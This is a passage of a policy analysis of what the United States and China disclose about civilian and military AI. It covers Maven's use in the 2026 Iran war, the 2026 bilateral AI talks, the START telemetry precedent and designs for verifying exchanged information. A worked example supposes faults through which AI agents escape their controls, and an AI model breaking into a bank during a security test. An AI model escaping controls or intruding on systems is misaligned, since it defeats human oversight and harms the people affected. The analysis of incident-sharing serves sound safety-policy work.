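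In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Together, these ceilings exceed the total value of all 2,090 priced contracts in the Chinese data. The Pentagon may spend less, but a Chinese analyst could still learn from the announcements which companies would supply the American armed forces with their most advanced models. An American analyst can't find anything on that scale in the PLA's notices. Smaller projects in the two countries look more alike. In April 2025, for example, the US Navy published a request to small companies for a "virtual agent" to combine and interpret data, which is close to what the PLA sought in many of its own requests.

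Americans outside the Pentagon also publish information it might prefer to withhold. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Chinese readers could learn about that weakness from an official report, without having to infer it from an engineer's recommendations. Journalists are another source, though the Pentagon has made their work harder. In October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their press passes rather than accept its new rules on reporting.

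The Pentagon is much less open about how well its AI works in combat. In the 2026 war in Iran, Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, sourced to American officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By November 26, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

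Even the model's supplier may not know what happened. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei stressed that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic can publish detailed results from its own tests of Claude and still be unable to say how the Pentagon used it, so the openness of American companies does not extend to the military use of their products.

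Chinese analysts nonetheless learned things from the strike that American analysts can't learn about the PLA. They know which system American forces used, roughly how fast it worked, and what some officials think went wrong. Most of this came out because the United States was at war and officials talked to reporters, not because the Pentagon disclosed it. Luo Yuan's old remark that America is transparent through its wars and China through its parades still has some truth. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its AI systems have no combat record to reveal.

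### How much of the contrast survives

American and Chinese AI companies are open about different things, so the usual picture of one side as open and the other as secretive is largely wrong. American companies publish more about risks, failures and intended behaviour, while Chinese companies more often publish the model itself, which is more useful to a rival with the skill to test it. Neither group publishes most of what a rival would need to copy its best work, and both have stronger reasons than before to keep that work private.

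The contrast is more accurate for the armed forces. The Pentagon publishes doctrine, names its major AI suppliers and faces scrutiny from auditors, Congress and the press. The PLA publishes thousands of small requests and lets its specialists complain in journals, but it has no independent critics of comparable reach. The difference is greatest for organisation and policy and smallest for fielded performance, which both sides treat as secret and which a rival preparing for war would most want to know.

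The overlap between commercial and military AI also helps American analysts. Probasco and colleagues found that PLA units had asked for systems using DeepSeek's models. An American analyst can download a DeepSeek model and look for its weaknesses, but can't examine a version that a unit has adapted with its own data. A Chinese analyst studying the model inside Maven couldn't download it. He could only pay to use the commercial Claude, if Anthropic let him, and guess how much the Pentagon's version differed.

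## What each side would gain from exchanging information on AI

The United States and China have begun to discuss sharing some information on AI. Who would gain depends on what they share. Accident reports, lists of data centres and model weights differ in how much the other side already knows about them and how much disclosure would hurt the side that provides them.

### What the two governments have agreed

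The talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said then that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He also said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

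Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither commits a government to disclose any particular fact. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

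On November 10, Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would cover how each country tests its models, but not necessarily the results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent gave two versions of their agreement on weapons (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). One was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker, since it would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. More than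 a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Neither government seems to have said publicly what it would refuse to disclose about AI. Their open disagreement is about rules, with Trump rejecting global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The choice of officials may also limit what the governments can share, because economic officials have led the AI talks and probably know little about weapons. The armed forces separately plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which China's Foreign Ministry described only briefly (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

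Bessent has said he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", but some Americans would value the talks even without an equal exchange. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy in Beijing, who called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going". She warned that without it the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remarks would give Chinese officials good reason to say little. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

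The disagreement about reciprocity was more open in earlier unofficial exchanges on nuclear weapons. American participants wanted official talks that China would not agree to, while the Chinese scholars Zhu and Bo thought a weaker state could keep its capabilities secret if it was honest about its intentions. Chinese officials could apply the same reasoning to AI as long as they think their country is behind.

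### Six kinds of information

The entries in this table are judgments from public evidence, and secret intelligence on either side could make them wrong.

| Information | What Washington probably knows about China | What Beijing probably knows about the United States | What disclosure would mainly add | Possible cost to the discloser | Could the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre locations and size | Most large sites | Most large sites, with more published detail | Small or hidden sites, chip types, users | Targets for sabotage; for China, stricter export controls | Yes for large sites, poorly for small ones |
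| Results of dangerous-capability tests | What its own tests of open-weight models show | What companies publish | Results for unreleased models | Reveals who is ahead | Only by running the model |
| Accidents and near misses | Little | Cases that companies publish | Causes, early warning, whether harm was intended | Embarrassment, exposed weaknesses | Often the fault, rarely the intention |
| Rules on human control of weapons | Little beyond general statements | The Pentagon's public directive | Chinese rules, American exceptions | Shows a rival which links to cut | The text, but hardly the practice |
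| Military systems in use and their performance | Requests, small contracts, parades | Large contracts, some wartime use | Which units use what, and how well it works | Weaknesses a rival could exploit | Rarely, outside a war |
| Model weights and training methods | Many leading Chinese weights | Published research, few leading weights | The strongest private models | The lead itself | Weights yes, methods only at great expense |

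Declarations of large data centres would be the easiest to check but would add the least, because satellites find such sites well. A list of chips and their users would add more, but it would also harm China more, since American officials could use it to enforce export controls. The Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. The new restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

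Chinese test results for open-weight models would add little, because American agencies can run their own tests. Results for unreleased models would give either side new information, but they would also show who was ahead. In some theoretical models of a race, that knowledge makes both sides take more risks. Beijing might also read too much into a company's results. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

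Exchanging test methods, as Bessent proposes, would reveal less. Each government could run the other's tests on any model it can access. But a developer who knows a test can train a model to pass it.

China would have more to disclose about human control of weapons, because the PLA has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive. Neither side would learn much about practice from reading the other's rules, because a strike approved by an officer looks the same from outside as one launched by software alone. The rules may also change. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They note that such a promise can lose its value when new leaders take office, or when gaining power changes what the current leaders want. A promise to keep humans in control of weapons has the same weakness.

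Model weights are a special case because handing them over gives a rival the capability itself. An equal exchange of each country's best models would benefit China far more than the United States. China would receive models that American companies keep private, while the United States would mostly receive models it can already download, apart from closed ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. The argument that disclosure favours the less informed side fits this case best, since China would be less informed because its own companies publish so much.

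### Working through an exchange of accident reports

Suppose that American laboratories have discovered six ways in which AI agents can escape their controls, and Chinese laboratories have discovered four. Two of these faults are on both lists. If each side reports everything, the United States learns of two new faults and China of four. Counting facts as before, the American balance is

2 − 4 = −2

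But an accident in one country can harm the other, for example if an agent spreads through the internet. Suppose that each fault a country does not know about has a 10% chance of causing an accident there within a year. An accident costs that country 100 and the other country 50, and a warning always prevents it. The exchange then saves the United States

2 × 10% × 100 + 4 × 10% × 50 = 40

and saves China

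4 × 10% × 100 + 2 × 10% × 50 = 50

The second term in each sum is the harm from accidents that no longer happen abroad. If each new report harms its sender by 5 because it exposes weaknesses, the United States still has a net gain of 20 and China has one of 40. If accidents caused no harm across borders, the United States would only break even.

In reality, American companies publish reports of some of their accidents. Suppose China has already read about three of the four faults that would otherwise be new to it. The United States' net gain from the exchange is still 20, but China's falls to 10. China therefore has less reason to take part, which is consistent with the argument about open countries.

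Published reports usually come too late to help in a crisis. If an American model broke into a Chinese bank during a security test that went wrong, officials in Beijing would want to know within hours whether it was an attack. A prompt alert could give them an explanation that satellites can't provide and that a published report would provide only months later.

The side receiving such an alert could check only part of it. Engineers can often reproduce a technical fault, especially if they have the model's weights, but this wouldn't show what the other government intended. A government could order an intrusion and call it an accident, or invent an alarming fault to make its rival slow down. Detailed logs would make both kinds of lie harder, but they would also reveal more about the model.

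Exchanging accident reports probably leaves both countries better off, provided that the reports explain how to prevent a fault without explaining how to build a better model. Ding models the danger that a public warning prompts a rival to speed up, and a confidential channel would reduce that danger.

### Working through an exchange on fielded military systems

Now suppose that each country's armed forces use AI in 50 systems. From announcements, auditors and wars, China knows the main facts about 30 of the American ones. The United States knows them for only 10 of the Chinese ones. If both disclose everything truthfully, the United States learns about 40 systems and China about 20, so China's balance is

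20 − 40 = −20

As the less visible side, China would give up more in an exchange. It could still come out ahead if giving away a fact hurt it less than half as much as learning one helped it, but that seems unlikely for weapons. A rival that knows which radio signals confuse a drone can use them against it, and one that knows how a targeting model recognises a tank can disguise its tanks. China could retrain a model after disclosing the model's weaknesses, but the disclosure would then be out of date.

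These numbers are guesses, and different ones could reverse the result. If American hackers had penetrated the PLA's networks and Washington already knew of 40 of the 50 Chinese systems, it would learn of only 10 more from an exchange, and China would gain on balance. But Beijing can't easily find out how much Washington knows, and a cautious officer would not disclose secrets on the assumption that they had probably leaked.

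Chinese specialists have published concerns that the PLA is behind in military AI. If they are right, full disclosure would confirm a weakness that China can now keep ambiguous. If they are wrong, Beijing might want to show off a few systems, but American analysts could not check the performance figures without seeing the systems used in combat.

Some facts about fielded systems would be worth disclosing anyway. If a drone automatically flies home when it loses contact with its operators, its owner may want the other side to know, so that nobody mistakes a lost drone for an attack. Each government would learn much less about the other's strength from an exchange limited to such facts, and both might accept it for that reason.

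### The precedent of missile telemetry

The United States and Russia faced a similar problem over the telemetry from their missile tests. START I, a 1991 treaty that reduced both countries' strategic weapons, required each side to broadcast the telemetry unencrypted, with limited exceptions. Each also had to hand over recordings from all its flight tests and the data needed to interpret them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This helped each side follow the other's missile development.

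New START, signed in 2010, did not limit new types of ballistic missile, so the old formula was no longer necessary, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Russia argued during the negotiations that it should no longer have to share telemetry, and the dispute delayed the treaty. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), a paper from Russia's PIR Center, attributes the compromise to American domestic politics, because the Senate wanted to keep the exchange as a confidence-building measure. The two sides agreed to exchange telemetry annually "on a parity basis" for up to five launches each, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

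In practice they exchanged much less, as the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission set the number at one launch per side every year from 2012 to 2019. An opinion article in The Daily Signal criticised the single exchange as a bad precedent while Russia was building several new missiles. The PIR Center's paper pointed out that so few recordings would not help the United States improve its missile defences. Exchanging equal numbers of recordings therefore didn't guarantee that both sides gained equally, and the low quota protected the side that feared losing more from the exchange.

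The treaty's annex on telemetry, which the U.S. Government has published, sets out the procedure:

1. Before a launch that a country might include in the exchange, it tells the other side which radio frequencies it will use. It may not encrypt those broadcasts. It may encrypt the broadcasts from every other launch.
2. Once the commission has set the year's number, both countries hand over their recordings at the same time, within 60 days.
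3. Each supplies the information needed to decode its recordings. On request it also sells the playback equipment and trains the other side's staff to use it.
4. A country that receives an incomplete or unreadable recording can complain. The other must then explain the problem or send a better one.

The annex excludes data from the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads. Each country could also withhold its most sensitive tests. But it had to decide before launch whether a test might be included, so it had to choose whether to encrypt without knowing how the missile would perform. The unencrypted broadcasts probably also let the other side compare the official recording with whatever its own antennas picked up.

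These rules provided a way to correct a bad recording, but they could not force a country to send one. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty and stopped meeting its telemetry obligations, which the U.S. State Department (2025) called a violation.

### Designs for unequal knowledge

One way to balance an exchange is to make the more visible side disclose more, since its rival already knows much of what it could disclose. In the example with 100 facts, A knows 80 of B's facts and B knows 40 of A's. A fact chosen at random from B's list has a 20% chance of being new to A, while one from A's list has a 60% chance of being new to B. For both sides to gain equally, B would have to disclose three facts for every one from A. But to justify that ratio, A would have to reveal how much it already knew, which could expose its sources. B would probably also resent having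 to disclose more than A.

The two sides could instead trade different kinds of information. In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) propose nine measures for the United States, Russia and China, and suggest negotiating the ones that mainly address one country's worries as part of a package that benefits everyone. A package on AI might trade Chinese accident reports for an American account of how the Pentagon keeps people in charge of choosing targets, giving each side information it has trouble getting on its own.

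Releasing information in phases limits how much one side gives away if the other fails to reciprocate. The Diplomat's *Telemetry Exchange Could Anchor China-US Strategic Stability Dialogues* suggests that the United States and China exchange missile telemetry on a reciprocal or phased basis. If A releases its 60 new facts in 12 batches of five and stops when B sends nothing back, it has given away five facts instead of 60. With a simultaneous handover, as under New START, neither side has to go first. The Pentagon had neither protection when it briefed China on cyber policy in 2014. The drawback of phasing is that governments will leave their most sensitive information for the last batches, which they may never reach.

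Governments can disclose totals without disclosing the details. Acton and colleagues propose that the United States and Russia confidentially declare, twice a year, how many sea-launched cruise missiles they have deployed, without revealing which ships carry them. Governments could declare their total AI computing power or the number of AI accidents they have had in the same way.

However, a well-informed rival can learn more from a total than it might seem, because it can subtract what it has already found. Suppose that China and the United States each declare computing power equal to 2 million H100 chips. If American analysts have already located 1.9 million in China, they can infer that they have missed roughly 100,000 and start looking for a hidden site. If Chinese analysts have located only 1.2 million in the United States, the other 800,000 could be almost anywhere, including in ordinary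 sites that they haven't yet counted. Declaring only totals therefore doesn't remove the advantage of better surveillance. Totals are safer to share for accidents, because subtraction would reveal only that some had gone unnoticed.

A neutral body could hold the details and release only what both sides need. Each government might send it confidential accident reports, and the body would alert both when it saw the same fault in both countries. Its staff would need to understand the reports, so they would learn some of the most valuable secrets in AI, and hackers would have a strong motive to break in. Patell and Guest list escrow, in which a third party holds something for two others, among the more speculative ways to make promises of restraint credible. A neutral body acceptable to both sides would also be hard to find, given that China strongly objected during the test-ban talks to relying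 on other countries' intelligence.

Some checks can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Acton and colleagues propose inspections to show that certain storage sites contain no nuclear warheads. The host could cover sensitive objects with a shroud, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to check that nothing underneath was nuclear. They also suggest letting Russia use its own instruments to measure the top speed of American missile interceptors during a test, which would reveal little about how the interceptors work.

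AI has no equivalent of a radiation detector, since no instrument can detect from outside whether a model is dangerous. Inspectors could bring their own questions and see only the model's score, but they would need to know that the host was running the right model. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from a file, would help. The code changes if anyone alters the file, but nobody can use it to reconstruct the contents. A government could publish a model's fingerprint and later show that the tested model matched it. This would prove that nobody had swapped the model after publication, but not that the government had no stronger model elsewhere.

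### Choosing what to hide

All these designs let the discloser choose some of what stays hidden. Russia and the United States each picked the missile tests they would share. In Acton and colleagues' inspections, hosts could refuse a site altogether. A government could report its minor accidents and omit the serious ones, or submit a weak model for testing. The side with more to hide could then earn a reputation for openness while revealing little.

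Selective disclosure is less of a problem for accident reports than for performance figures, because an accident report can be useful by itself. A warning about one dangerous fault helps the receiver even if the sender is concealing five others. But a government that sees only its rival's successful tests may badly overestimate the rival's whole force.

Rules can also limit each side's choice of what to show. Under New START, each side had to commit itself before it knew how a test would go. Acton and colleagues point out that the agreement would probably collapse amid accusations of bad faith if a country refused inspections too often. Each government could keep a numbered log of accidents, deposit a fingerprint of every entry, and let the other side pick a few entries at random to read. Neither government could then rewrite its entries or choose which ones to show.

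A government could still leave an accident out of the log, and its risk of getting caught would depend on what the other side could learn on its own. Suppose a government omits five accidents. A rival that independently learns of one accident in five has a 67% chance of catching at least one omission, while a rival that learns of only one in twenty has a 23% chance. The better-informed side can therefore enforce honest reporting more easily, even if it learns less from the reports. For AI accidents, that side may well be China, because American reporters, lawsuits and company disclosures would reveal many American omissions, while the United States would have to rely mostly on intercepts and informants.
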